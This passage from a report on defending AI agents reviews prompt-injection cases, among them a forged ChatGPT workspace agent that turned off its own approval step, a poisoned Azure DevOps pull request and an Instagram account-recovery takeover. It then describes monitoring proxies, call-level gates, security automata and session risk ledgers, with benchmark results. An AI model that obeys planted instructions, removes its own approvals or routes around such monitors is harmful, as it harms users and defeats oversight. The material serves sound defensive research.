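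The builder normally made an agent ask before taking actions such as sending email. But the builder also accepted changes to this setting in the description, so the text in the link could tell it to turn approvals off. The forged agent then ran every five minutes, checked the employee's inbox for new orders from the attacker, and sent back the results. The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* describes follow-up tests in which the agent found a database password in chat messages and sent colleagues a link to a fake login page.

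Zenity Labs compares this to cross-site request forgery, an older attack in which a web page makes a visitor's browser send a request to a site where the visitor is logged in. The browser is a confused deputy because it adds the visitor's login to a request the visitor never made. In AgentForger, the attacker's words reached the builder in the place reserved for the user's instructions. A monitor that treated only emails and web pages as untrusted would have missed them.

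This was a demonstration, and TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* reports no detected abuse. Zenity Labs told OpenAI on June 4, 2026, and OpenAI fixed the flaw on June 8 by removing the part of the link that held the description. That closes this route into the builder, but an approval step offers little protection if the agent that needs approval can remove it. If a description can still switch off approvals, planted text that reaches the builder another way could do the same.

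### The Azure DevOps server

Azure DevOps is Microsoft's service for managing software projects, and its MCP server lets AI coding agents read from those projects. An agent may read a pull request, which is a proposed change to a program, along with the description its submitter wrote. Text planted in that description could steer the agent into using its own access to the project.

Microsoft had a safeguard called spotlighting, which marks untrusted content to help the model distinguish it from instructions. According to eSecurity Planet's *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, researchers found that the server marked wiki pages and automated build output, but not pull request descriptions. Marking those too would remove the inconsistency, but the researchers note that some injections could still succeed.

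### Attempts, executed calls and losses

None of these cases shows how often agents comply with an attacker, but the Instagram case shows why the rate depends on what one counts.

| Stage | What it means in the Instagram case | What Meta disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted action | Someone asks for a reset on an account they don't own, and the assistant tries to start it | No number |
| Executed action | The software sends the link to the wrong address | No number |
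| Access | An outsider logs in to the account | Up to 20,225 people, if Meta counted as it did in Nebraska |
| Loss | The outsider reads messages, posts in the owner's name or sells the username | Meta did not know what personal information, if any, outsiders had accessed |

The number of cases can fall sharply from one stage to the next. A working address check would have left the number of attempts unchanged but reduced the number of wrongly sent links to zero. Two-factor authentication worked one stage later. The assistant could still send the link and the attacker could still change the password, but could not log in. In such a case the assistant still executed an unauthorised request against the account, but Meta's count does not include the account's owner.

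Tests of agents usually measure the attack success rate, the share of attack trials that reach their goal. This rate describes the model if the goal is only for the model to propose a tool call, and the product if the call must also get past the software around the model. A monitoring proxy that blocks every harmful call would reduce the second rate to zero without changing the first. Neither rate measures losses, since tests normally use accounts and money whose loss would harm no one.

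The number of attempts matters just as much. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a p = 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and about 63% in a hundred. Real attempts are rarely independent. An attacker can learn from each failure, which makes success more likely than the formula predicts, while repeating a text that the model reliably refuses achieves nothing. Two models may be equally resistant even if one developer reports a 1% success rate for single attempts and another reports 63% for a hundred.

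Even if the Instagram tool's model had refused 99 of every 100 improper requests, under the same formula an attacker would have had an even chance of taking over a particular account after about 69 attempts, which a script can make quickly. Limits on repeated requests would have helped, but comparing the email address would have stopped the attack at the first attempt.

A compliance rate also depends on which safeguards were on. For Comet, a tester could measure the model alone, the model with Perplexity's injection detector, or the whole browser with 1Password on the list of blocked sites. In the last setup, the agent should never reach the vault, however easily the model is deceived. Confirmation requests are harder to test because the result depends on the person who is asked. Zenity Labs warns that people who see many requests begin to approve them without reading. A test in which a simulated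 user rejects every harmful action would therefore make the product look safer than it is.

### Why incident lists give no rate

Calculating a success rate from real incidents requires knowing how many attacks people attempted, including those that failed. Companies seldom know this, because an agent that ignores a planted instruction may leave no sign of the attack. The number of successful attacks is also uncertain, because companies may not detect them. By Meta's own dates, the Instagram attack went on for more than six weeks before the company discovered it. For AgentForger, "no detected abuse" is reassuring only to the extent that OpenAI could have recognised an agent forged under a real employee's name.

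Public lists also mix real attacks with demonstrations. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards that includes the Comet findings. Its entry, *Zero-Click Prompt Injection in Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Enables Credential Theft* (2026), reasonably appears there as a hazard, but it records what researchers showed to be possible and no known theft. The list could grow if more researchers examine AI browsers, even if criminals do nothing new.

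Reporting rules also affect which incidents become public. The public has a number for Instagram because Meta notified state attorneys general about personal data that outsiders might have accessed. An agent that pays a false invoice may expose no personal data, and the company that lost the money may prefer to keep quiet. A list of incidents might also count the Instagram takeovers as a single entry, the same as a demonstration on one researcher's laptop.

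## How does a monitoring proxy intercept and check an agent's calls?

A monitoring proxy receives each call after the model proposes it and before any tool runs it. Ordinary software can then apply a fixed rule to the call, such as the address check that failed in Meta's account recovery. For this to work, the proxy must know who is asking and what the call will actually do, and every action the agent takes must go through the proxy.

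### One call through the proxy

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, uses the example of an agent that manages payments for a merchant. The merchant's earnings go to the account acct_MERCHANT_001. An attacker's text then leads the model to propose this call:

update_payout_account(account=acct_ATTACKER_999)

If the agent uses MCP, the proxy sits between the client and the server. The client connects to the proxy as if it were the server, and the proxy connects to the real server as a client, so both the call and the result pass through it.

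The proxy then parses the message. Since July 2026, the method and the tool name also appear in headers outside the message body. A gateway can therefore route traffic by the method header without inspecting the rest (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A security check still needs the body, because the account number is there. The proxy also has to check that the headers and body agree, or an attacker could name a harmless tool in one and a dangerous tool in the other. In *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, Liu (2026) removed this comparison from a test system, and two attacks that the system had blocked then succeeded.

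Next, the proxy identifies the caller. Liu points out that the client information in an MCP request is optional and descriptive. The proxy therefore has to get the principal from a login that the host has verified. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) explains that, without sessions, a server that needs to link calls issues a handle, an identifier that the client sends back as an ordinary argument. Anyone who copies a handle can send it, so someone has to check that it belongs to the caller.

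The proxy must also find out which resource the call will actually affect. A file path can lead outside the folder it seems to point to, and two names can refer to the same account. In Liu's design, the adapter (the code that connects the system to a tool) reports the resource it will access, and the system ignores any hint from the caller. This works only if the adapter reports the resource accurately.

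Only then can the proxy look up the policy. Liu's rule allows a call by principal p, using capability c on resource r at time t, only if there is a grant that is active at t and matches p, c and r, along with the scope of the operation. The proxy has four possible responses:

- **Allow.** It forwards the call unchanged.
- **Deny.** It returns an error, as it should for the attacker's account. The specification from Model Context Protocol (2026) advises software that reports its own errors in the protocol's format to make sure nobody can mistake them for the other party's. A proxy should follow the same advice, so that a refusal doesn't look like a broken tool.
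- **Hold for approval.** It waits for a person. In Liu's system, an approval is valid once, for one principal and one exact request, and it expires. The system checks the grant again afterwards, in case somebody revoked it while the call was waiting.
- **Modify.** It changes the call or the result, for instance by removing personal data. This is riskier for arguments that determine the action. A proxy that reduced an excessive payment to the permitted maximum would execute a payment that nobody had ordered.

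After forwarding a call, the proxy checks the result, because it will enter the model's context and may contain planted instructions or secrets. The proxy can filter the text, record its source, or give the agent a handle instead of a secret.

Finally, the proxy writes a log entry. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a list of 38 threats to MCP systems, points out that the protocol has no built-in audit trail, so an attacker who works through an agent may leave no evidence. It recommends a proxy or gateway that logs every tool call in tamper-proof storage. Liu adds that each refusal needs its own record of the caller, operation, resource and reason, without copying passwords or protected content into the log.

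A product called a proxy may not do all this. Shen and colleagues compared five security tools, two of them proxies, against their list of 38 threats and found that the five together covered at most 18. None covered indirect prompt injection or missing logs. The gap in logging is surprising because Shen and colleagues recommend a logging proxy as the remedy, and they credit one of the two proxies with real-time monitoring.

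### Where to put it

Complete mediation requires a check on every use of authority. Mellafe Zuvic traces the principle to a 1975 article by Saltzer and Schroeder on protecting information in computers. Connecting the proxy to every tool isn't enough if the agent can also run commands and read the key for the payment service, because it can then write a short script that calls the service directly, bypassing the proxy. The proxy should hold the key instead of the agent, or be placed where the script's requests must pass through it.

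| Position | Information available | What can go round it |
|---|---|---|
| Hook inside the application | Tool names and arguments, and potentially the user's request and the conversation | Other code in the same process, scripts the agent runs, tools that nobody connected to the hook |
| Sidecar, a separate program on the same machine | Whatever the application sends it, usually tool names and arguments | Direct connections and commands that don't use the sidecar |
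| MCP gateway, shared by many agents | MCP calls, arguments and results | Local tools and anything that doesn't use MCP |
| Operating-system boundary | File operations and network requests, from tools and scripts alike | Only channels that the boundary leaves open |

Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-DPT*, favour running many checks in the application because it has access to the tool descriptions, the intended action and the state of the system before anything irreversible happens. They also find that existing defences concentrate on individual tools and leave gaps in the application, the network transport and the software supply chain. However, a hook shares a process with the code it is supposed to control, and Liu concedes that a malicious adapter in that process could change the system's internal data.

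A monitor at the operating-system boundary has trouble interpreting what happens, a problem that *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) calls the semantic gap. A tool-level monitor can tell that an argument is the recipient of a payment, whereas a boundary monitor receives a web request containing some text. A rule about recipients is therefore easy to write for a tool-level monitor but may be impossible to write for a boundary monitor.

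Mellafe Zuvic says the protection is the same in each position he considers (a hook, a sidecar or a gateway), provided that every call with side effects passes through the check. This condition is correct but hard to meet, though it is much easier to meet at the boundary than inside an application. A company with valuable systems could reasonably check calls in both places, with precise rules for known tools inside the application and a check at the boundary for all other calls.

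### Exposing a tool and authorising a call

Many developers already restrict their agents by choosing which tools to offer them. Mellafe Zuvic calls this capability gating, though it is unrelated to Hardy's capability tokens. Gating determines whether the agent can change the payout account at all, while per-call authorisation determines whether this principal may change it to this account now. A type check would accept acct_ATTACKER_999 because it is a well-formed account name.

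He searched the public source code of three popular agent-building toolkits for a fixed check on argument values that runs before the tool and blocks the call if the result is uncertain.

- **LangChain and LangGraph** look up the tool by the name the model gave, usually validate the shape of the arguments, and run it. Developers can attach callbacks that observe the call, but a callback's return value doesn't reliably stop it. They can also add human approval, which is not on by default.
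- **LlamaIndex** checks that the tool exists and passes it the model's arguments. If the tool doesn't exist, the model gets a "not found" message, and no security alert follows.
- **The Stripe Agent Toolkit**, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe, lets developers list permitted actions and restrict the key. Within those limits, it forwards the model's choice of amount, customer and other payment details. Mellafe Zuvic did not examine Stripe's remote MCP server, which may have further checks.

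All three toolkits had capability gating by default, but none had the per-call check. In a test with a simulated payment system, LangChain executed the call that changed the payout account. Mellafe Zuvic calls the toolkits confused deputies by default, but only where a developer exposes tools with side effects and adds no checks. He doesn't claim to have found a software vulnerability. A general-purpose library can't know which accounts belong to a merchant, but it could refuse to run a payment tool until the developer supplies a list of them.

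A crude check may stop few attacks. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) compares monitors on 33 effective variants of an attack. A list of permitted tools would admit 27 of them, a naive monitor 18, a hardened one 6 and the strictest design 1. In a partly simulated test, an attacker who kept varying the input beat the naive monitor within 25 attempts 84.6% of the time and the hardened one 30.8% of the time. The two monitors performed the same against attackers who didn't vary their input this way, so an ordinary test would not have shown which was better.

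### ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic's own control, ScopeGate, takes a tool name, its arguments and some trusted context, and returns "allow" or "deny" without using an LLM.

1. If the policy doesn't list the tool, deny.
2. If an argument has a list of permitted values and the value isn't on it, deny.
3. If the tool moves money, deny unless the amount a is a finite number and 0 ≤ a ≤ ceiling.
4. If the tool needs an idempotency key, a unique label that lets a service recognise a repeated request, deny unless the trusted context contains one.
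5. Otherwise allow. If an error occurs at any step, deny.

The payout call fails at step 2, because the only permitted value is acct_MERCHANT_001.

Denying on every error is called failing closed. An early version had a bug involving NaN ("not a number"), the special value computers use for results such as zero divided by zero. It denied a payment if a > ceiling, but every size comparison with NaN is false, so NaN would get through. Step 3 instead checks that the amount is within the range, and NaN fails that check. The drawback of failing closed is that a broken proxy also stops legitimate work.

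The policy must also come from a source the model can't change. An attacker's text can change the account the model proposes, but not the list ScopeGate checks it against. If the model could add accounts to that list, the same text could corrupt both. Mellafe Zuvic goes further, requiring that no part of the policy come from any model's output, even text drafted before the agent started, and that the policy stay fixed throughout the conversation. Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production* reports a similar proposal for agents that manage computer networks, where the model may draft a change but a gate outside its control decides whether to apply it.

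This rule is safe but restrictive. If the merchant really opens a new bank account, someone has to update the list by hand and start a new conversation. Some defences relax the rule. Progent, which Hempel and colleagues tested, lets an LLM derive the permissions from the user's task. It still reduced attack success from 47.0% to 11.5% on a standard benchmark, so a model-written policy can be useful, but it offers no guarantee.

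ScopeGate's steps have two further limits. They don't check an argument that has no list of permitted values, unless it is a payment amount. They also don't check the principal, although Mellafe Zuvic's definition of per-call authorisation includes it, because the published algorithm uses the context only to look for the idempotency key. An operator who wanted to stop an employee from reading everybody's salary would therefore have to load a separate policy for each user.

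Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate in three main ways:

| Test | What happened |
|---|---|
| 48 prepared attacks, such as disguised characters, altered tool names, wrong data types and odd amounts | ScopeGate allowed 0 |
| 40 rounds in which the model GLM-5.2 attacked and learned the reason for each refusal | ScopeGate allowed 0 of 29 unauthorised calls. Nine other attempts were malformed, and two were harmless and went through |
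| 10 legitimate calls by two models | ScopeGate refused 0 |

It also denied the false payout in all ten trials with Latam-GPT, a Latin American model that proposed the payout every time. These results are good evidence that the code compares values correctly, even when someone has tried to disguise them. The tests used a single permitted account, so they don't show whether a real company's list would be complete.

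The ten legitimate calls prove very little. If ScopeGate wrongly refuses a share q of legitimate calls, and the calls are independent, the chance that it accepts ten in a row is (1 − q)^10. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the q for which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − q)^10 = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

The result therefore doesn't rule out a gate that wrongly refuses about a quarter of legitimate calls. Lowering that upper bound to 1% would take about 300 calls without a mistake, and those calls would have to resemble the ones the company's agents actually make.

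### How often models propose such calls

Mellafe Zuvic also reports how often 27 models attempted an unauthorised call when planted text presented it as part of the user's task. The mean attack success rate was 0.603 for 12 cheaper models suited to large volumes of traffic, and 0.189 for 15 flagship models. An attack counted as successful if the model attempted the call, and the test environment prevented real damage.

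The averages hide large differences between models. GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air attempted the call every time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never did. Some flagship models also had high rates. Mellafe Zuvic gives no confidence interval for the gap between the groups, and he sorted the models by cost without knowing which ones companies use.

The wording of the attack mattered at least as much. In separate tests, GLM-4.7 attempted the call in 28.3% of trials when the planted text was crude and in 100% when it seemed to belong to the task. For Mistral Large, the rate rose from 2.7% to 45.9%. One author wrote all the attacks, and each took place in a single exchange, so the rates could be quite different elsewhere.

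With a strict proxy, an attack's success depends less on the choice of model. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* simulates models that range from very resistant to very compliant. Across that range, the success rate of a single attack rose from 2.2% to 98.2% against a guardrail, but only from 0.5% to 7.7% against one of the monitor-based defences.

### Kairos: holding an action until its purpose is clearer

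ScopeGate has to allow or refuse each call as soon as it arrives. Hempel and colleagues describe a case where that is too early. A coding agent follows a setup guide from the web, and one step is to install a pre-commit hook, a script that runs whenever someone records a change to the code. Many legitimate projects use such scripts, so refusing the installation would break normal work, but allowing it might leave an attacker's program in place.

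Kairos runs the agent in a small virtual machine and controls its access to the project's files and the network. It can release, refuse or defer an action. When it defers a file change, it applies the change to a copy that only the agent can access, so the agent can continue working. For example, the deferred change might add a script that runs when the agent records its work. If the script then tries to send out a private key, Kairos refuses the request and discards the script.

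Kairos can also hold an outgoing message while giving the agent a stand-in reply. It can't do this when the agent needs the real answer, such as when fetching a web page, so it decides whether to allow those requests before sending them.

Kairos decides most actions using the operator's policy. It refuses an action if a rule forbids it. It releases an action if the values that determine what it does, such as the recipient or the command, come from a trusted source and the destination may receive the data. It defers everything else to an "oracle", which can be a person but was a separate LLM in the tests. The oracle can't overturn a refusal. Kairos treats an unreadable answer from the oracle as a refusal.

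The tests used three benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, with 629 attack cases. AgentDyn's tasks are more open-ended, and AutoDojo has an attacker that rewrites its text over six rounds. An attack counts as successful only if the agent completes the attacker's goal.

| Benchmark and agent | Attack success without Kairos | With Kairos | Harmless tasks completed without Kairos | With Kairos |
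|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 2.7% | 82.7% | 85.1% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8% | 1.7% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| AutoDojo, GPT-4o mini | 52.4% | 8.8% | 66.7% | 65.3% |

When Hempel and colleagues made Kairos refuse everything it would normally defer, attack success on AgentDojo stayed about the same, but the agent completed only 42.7% of harmless tasks. The fixed policy therefore provided most of the security, and the oracle made the system usable. Deferral reduced task completion on AgentDyn, where agents under attack completed 37.1% of the user's tasks with Kairos and 55.5% without it. Later steps often depended on actions that Kairos was still holding.

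These numbers come from benchmarks that simulate their tools, so Hempel and colleagues connected Kairos through an adapter instead of at the operating-system boundary. The adapter supplied the name and arguments of each call, and the policy specified which argument was the destination. At a real boundary, Kairos would have only file operations and web requests to work with, and its decisions could be worse. Hempel and colleagues did measure the delay added by the real mechanism, which was about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 per web request. The oracle increased token use by 17.7% on harmless tasks.

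The boundary gives a firmer guarantee. If the virtual machine has no other exits and the monitor works correctly, no action on the project's files or the network takes effect until Kairos releases it, even if an attacker fully controls the agent. Kairos can still release the wrong actions. Some of AutoDojo's attacks succeeded because the user had told the agent to follow a document and the oracle treated the attacker's text in it as authorised.

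### Eight rules for every call

Liu approaches the problem by listing eight invariants, conditions that must hold on every call even when the model obeys an attacker.

| Invariant | Example |
|---|---|
| I1. Descriptions grant no authority | A tool's description claims that the user has approved a transfer, and the claim changes nothing |
| I2. Approval requires a matching grant | A person clicks "yes", but the agent still can't write to a file for which it has no grant |
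| I3. The check uses the real resource | A caller names a harmless note while the tool would open a secret one |
| I4. The grant belongs to the caller | Another user can't use it, but a person with a delegated grant can |
| I5. The grant covers this operation and resource now | An expired or revoked grant fails |
| I6. Explicit transfers respect data labels | Personal data can't go through a managed transfer to a destination that doesn't accept it |
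| I7. Each refusal leaves its own record | The log of an earlier, permitted call doesn't count as evidence |
| I8. Protocol and approval context must fit the request | An agent can't reuse an old approval for a second payment |

I2 limits the damage when users approve requests without reading them, because an approval can only permit an action that a grant already covers.

Liu built the rules into two systems. One, HCP, is a central program that tracks tasks and handles. The other is a lighter gateway that passes calls to a service with its own checks. He ran 18 scripted attacks and 25 legitimate tasks on both systems and on three weaker setups.

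| Setup | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Connection only | 18 of 18 | 25 of 25 |
| Connection-level checks, with every approval granted | 11 of 18 | 24 of 25 |
| The same checks, with every risky approval declined | 3 of 18, and 1 unclear | 14 of 25 |
| HCP | 0 of 18 | 25 of 25 |
| Gateway | 0 of 18 | 25 of 25 |

The perfect scores are limited evidence because Liu wrote the rules, the attacks and both systems, but the experiment does show that a gateway can enforce the rules as well as a central program. He also removed 16 checks from HCP one at a time. Without the check for a matching grant, six more attacks succeeded. The removals also showed that a system can pass the whole suite and still have a serious vulnerability. Removing the check on the real resource did not change the results of the 18 attacks, but a separate test showed that a caller could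 then read something without permission.

A test with live models used 24 tasks from AgentDojo. The planted text reached GPT-6.1 Sol in 141 of 144 sessions, but the model never attempted the attacker's action, so the test doesn't show how well the proxies would have protected it. DeepSeek V4 Pro completed the attacker's goal in four sessions without protection. With protection, the gateway blocked all seven calls it received that were aimed at such goals, and HCP blocked all three that it received. Liu acknowledges that the change in completed attacks was too small to be statistically significant.

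Checking calls adds little delay compared with the model's response time. The gateway added at most 0.10 milliseconds to a file copy that took about 2.3 milliseconds, and HCP added about 0.3, while GPT-6.1 Sol typically took 4.6 seconds for each response. HCP keeps its tasks and logs in memory, and its memory use grew by 7.7 megabytes over a thousand tasks, compared with 0.7 for the gateway.

Writing the grants is a much bigger problem. Liu took the permitted write operations and their targets from AgentDojo's model solutions, so both systems received a nearly ideal policy for each task. Even so, in 13 sessions an agent failed a task that it had completed without protection. A real operator has no model solution and must decide what the agent may do before knowing which steps the task will take.

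## How can a monitor judge a chain of actions rather than one call?

A proxy can check every call correctly and still let a harmful series through, because the policy may permit each call individually. To stop the series, the proxy has to record what the agent has already done and use that record when it decides whether to allow the next call.

### How harmless calls add up

*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) describes the simplest case, an agent with one tool that reads files and another that sends email. Neither tool is malicious, and an office assistant needs both, but together they let the agent send a confidential file to a stranger.

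*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which no data leaves. An attacker asks an agent to compress a patent application into a ZIP archive, then to delete the original because the archive contains a copy. Later the attacker asks it to free up space by deleting all ZIP files, which destroys the only remaining copy. In the paper's experiments, chains of this kind led GPT-4.1 to take the harmful last step in over 90% of cases. The attacker talks to the agent directly, but a monitor would face the same difficulty if the requests came from planted text.

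For the email, a monitor needs a record of which data the agent has read. For the archive, it needs a record of the state of the files, so that it can check whether the original still exists.

### A security automaton

The standard way to write a rule about a series of actions is a security automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed number of states as calls arrive. It consists of:

- a finite set of states Q, with a starting state q₀;
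- a set Σ of call types, into which the proxy sorts each call;
- a transition function δ(q, c), which gives the next state after a call of type c in state q;
- a decision function d(q, c), which returns "allow" or "deny".

The current state is the automaton's only record of the past. Suppose a company wants to stop an agent from sending anything outside after it has read a secret. Three states are enough:

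| State | Ordinary call | Reading a secret | Sending outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Allow, stay in Clean | Allow, go to Exposed | Allow, stay in Clean |
| Exposed | Allow, stay in Exposed | Allow, stay in Exposed | Deny, go to Halted |
| Halted | Deny | Deny | Deny |

Once a session enters the Halted state, a person must review it before the agent can continue. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the morning's email, and one message contains a planted instruction to retrieve the payroll file.

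| Malicious trace | State before | Decision | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| read_email(inbox) | Clean | Allow | Clean |
| read_file(payroll.xlsx) | Clean | Allow | Exposed |
| send_email(to=outsider) | Exposed | Deny | Halted |

On another day, the agent sends out a press release and then works on the payroll:

| Legitimate trace | State before | Decision | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| read_file(press_release.docx) | Clean | Allow | Clean |
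| send_email(to=journalist) | Clean | Allow | Clean |
| read_file(payroll.xlsx) | Clean | Allow | Exposed |
| write_file(payroll_summary.xlsx) | Exposed | Allow | Exposed |

Both traces include reading the payroll and sending an email outside the company, so a list of permitted tools would treat them alike. The automaton distinguishes them by the order of the actions. But it would also stop an agent that read the payroll and then emailed a supplier about a meeting time, because its state records only that the agent has read a secret, not what the email contains. It also works only if somebody has labelled payroll.xlsx as secret and the proxy can identify which addresses are outside the company.

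According to *VIGIL* (2026), Fred Schneider showed that a monitor that watches actions and stops forbidden ones can enforce safety properties that a security automaton can recognise. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) defines a rule as a safety property if every sequence of actions that breaks it has a finite "bad prefix", a beginning that no later action can put right. One example is "Never send anything outside after reading a secret". "Answer every customer eventually" is not a safety property, because the agent could still answer however long a customer has waited. Adding a deadline makes it one, because the agent has broken the rule once the deadline passes without an answer.

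Many useful rules need very few states. *Agentproof* (2026) compiles its basic patterns into automata with two or three states, and each new event requires only a table lookup. The operator chooses whether a violation produces a warning, blocks the action, halts the agent or is referred to a person.

To enforce a rule such as "pay only accounts from an approved invoice", an automaton with only states would need a separate state for every possible set of accounts, so some recent monitors add memory. In *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026), the automaton has a memory alongside its states, and the policy can forbid combinations of state and memory contents. *Sapien* (2026) stores the results of completed calls in variables that later rules can use. If a customer lookup returns an account number, a rule can require the next payment to go to that number. Sapien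 also denies any call that doesn't fit a permitted continuation of the sequence. This protects against unforeseen chains, but the operator has to foresee every legitimate order of steps.

Coding agents can run arbitrary commands, so a monitor may learn little from the call itself about what will happen. *Tether* (2026) infers the agent's actions from the requests its programs make to the operating system, then applies rules that take earlier actions into account. On two benchmarks, counting only sessions whose actions it can model, it caught every violation and raised false alarms on 2.3% to 5.0% of harmless sessions.

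### Forbidden combinations

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, builds a monitor around lists of actions that must not occur together. His Agentic Principal Chain (APC) keeps an authorisation record for each session at a gateway outside the model. The record includes a scope

S = (R, A, D, X),

where R is the set of permitted resources, A the permitted types of action, D the permitted classes of data, and X the forbidden pairs of action types. If X contains the pair {read, send outside}, an agent that has done one cannot do the other for the rest of the session.

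An attacker can get around a rule against a pair of actions by adding an intermediate step. For example, an agent could read a document, write its contents somewhere else, and then send the copy through an internal channel. APC can therefore also forbid ordered sequences of three or more action types, and it denies the call that would complete one. The gateway's other checks cover the caller's identity, the request's task and parameters, spending and damage limits, approvals for high-impact actions, whether the log is available, and whether the action fits the purpose declared at the start.

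When one agent delegates to another, the gateway combines their scopes:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

This enforces attenuation and means that prohibitions can only accumulate. Muruaga uses this, together with limits that count what earlier agents have already used, to prove that a handover never expands the set of resources a compromised agent can affect. The record of earlier actions also covers the whole session, so an orchestrator can't avoid a forbidden pair of actions by giving the second one to a sub-agent.

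He also proves that the pair check prevents every prohibited outcome, provided that each one requires both actions of at least one pair in X. To reach such an outcome, an agent would have to carry out both actions, but the gateway would deny the second because the first was already on record. The proof assumes that the gateway handles calls one at a time and that X doesn't change during the session. In practice, the hard part is making X complete, and the tests show what happens when a pair is missing.

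| Test | Kind of attack | Success without APC | Success with APC |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, 544 cases | Stealing data | 100% | 0% |
| The same, with one pair missing from X | Stealing data | 100% | 39.9% |
| InjecAgent, 510 cases | Direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| Agent Security Bench, 200 cases | Disruptive | 100% | 0% |
| Agent Security Bench, 200 cases | Stealthy | 100% | 30.0% |
| AgentDojo | Sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the target | 0% |
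| AgentDojo | Destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo | Manipulation | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Most of the direct-harm attacks in InjecAgent succeeded because they needed only one action, which was within the agent's scope, so a rule about combinations of actions doesn't apply to them. The stealthy attacks that got through used tools that export data but that the classifier had labelled as tools that write data.

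No model chose the attack calls in these tests. For InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench, Muruaga checked whether the gateway would deny a prepared call. In AgentDojo, a program inserted the attacker's call after the agent's first legitimate one, as if the attacker fully controlled the model. This is a sensible way to test a gateway because a cautious model can't inflate its results. But the inserted attacks follow a simple pattern, and Muruaga designed the more elaborate attacks himself. The paper's total of 3,154 instances includes 949 runs that measure usefulness and 99 delegation scenarios. Its AgentDojo groups also overlap.

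The restrictions made the agent less useful. Claude Sonnet 4.6's task completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway denied everything that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve. In banking, the rate fell from 68.8% to 50.0% in the first case and to 58.8% in the second.

Coarse rules probably cause part of this problem. A pair applies regardless of order, and "read" covers press releases as well as payrolls. With {read, send outside} in X, the legitimate trace above would fail at its second call unless the operator had defined separate types for public and secret files. A session's declared purpose can lift a pair when the task needs both actions. An agent that reads and pays invoices needs this exception, but the pair then doesn't protect against a false invoice. The ordered sequences stay in force whatever the purpose.

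Muruaga compared APC with Progent, whose rules examine the tool and arguments of the current call. With hand-written policies, Progent also reduced attack success to 0% in the domains he could test, and the agents remained about as useful. The idea behind APC is sound, but this comparison gives no evidence that checking combinations stops more attacks than a careful policy for single calls. Showing that would require testing attacks in which every call satisfies such a policy.

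### AIRGuard and cumulative risk

An operator who can't list every forbidden combination might instead let suspicion build up over a session. Qin, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *AIRGuard*, describe a guard that keeps a ledger of the agent's actions. After step i, the ledger is

Lᵢ = Lᵢ₋₁ ∪ {(action, authority, trust, risk, decision, effect)ᵢ}.

Each ledger entry records what the agent tried to do, what it had permission to do, how trustworthy the source and target were, how risky the action looked, what the guard decided, and what happened. The guard computes a cumulative sequence risk σᵢ = S(Lᵢ) from the ledger and responds more strictly if the session matches a known pattern, such as reading a secret then sending data over the network, generating a script then running it, or adding a hidden recipient then sending the email. Because the ledger includes refused actions, a failed attempt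 to read a password can count against a later network request.

AIRGuard has seven possible responses to an action: allow it, allow it with an audit entry, ask the user, inspect it, run it in a sandbox, quarantine it or block it. The risk estimate can make the response stricter, but it can never permit an action that the user's task or the company's policy didn't authorise.

Qin and colleagues tested it on two benchmarks. AgentTrap has 91 attacks, many of them hidden in add-on instructions and helper scripts, and 50 harmless tasks. DTAP-150 has 100 malicious and 50 harmless tasks that use MCP tools in areas such as finance and law.

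| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AIRGuard | With AIRGuard | Harmless tasks completed without AIRGuard | With AIRGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTrap, Haiku 4.5 | 20.9% | 3.3% | 88.0% | 84.0% |
| AgentTrap, Sonnet 4.6 | 36.3% | 5.5% | 88.0% | 84.0% |
| AgentTrap, GPT-5.4-mini | 13.2% | 8.8% | 94.0% | 90.0% |
| AgentTrap, GPT-5.3-codex | 63.7% | 9.9% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| DTAP-150, Haiku 4.5 | 18.0% | 6.0% | 94.0% | 76.0% |
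| DTAP-150, Sonnet 4.6 | 7.0% | 1.0% | 90.0% | 72.0% |
| DTAP-150, GPT-5.4-mini | 22.0% | 4.0% | 86.0% | 75.0% |
| DTAP-150, GPT-5.3-codex | 27.0% | 3.0% | 90.0% | 78.0% |

AIRGuard reduced attacks on both benchmarks. On DTAP-150, agents also completed more of the harmless tasks under AIRGuard than under two competing defences. With Haiku 4.5, for example, they completed 76% under AIRGuard, 52% under ARGUS and 42% under MELON.

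It is far less clear how much the ledger contributed. Qin and colleagues removed parts of the system in only one experiment, which compared the full guard with a version that just put the policy in the model's prompt. With GPT-5.4-mini on DTAP-150, the prompt alone reduced attack success from 22% to 17%, and the full guard reduced it to 4%. They did not test the guard without its sequence audit. In one of their case studies, a script would have hidden a note in a presentation. AIRGuard stopped the attack because the agent had permission to read, write and reply but not to run scripts, so a check on that single call would have been enough.

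### ChainWatch

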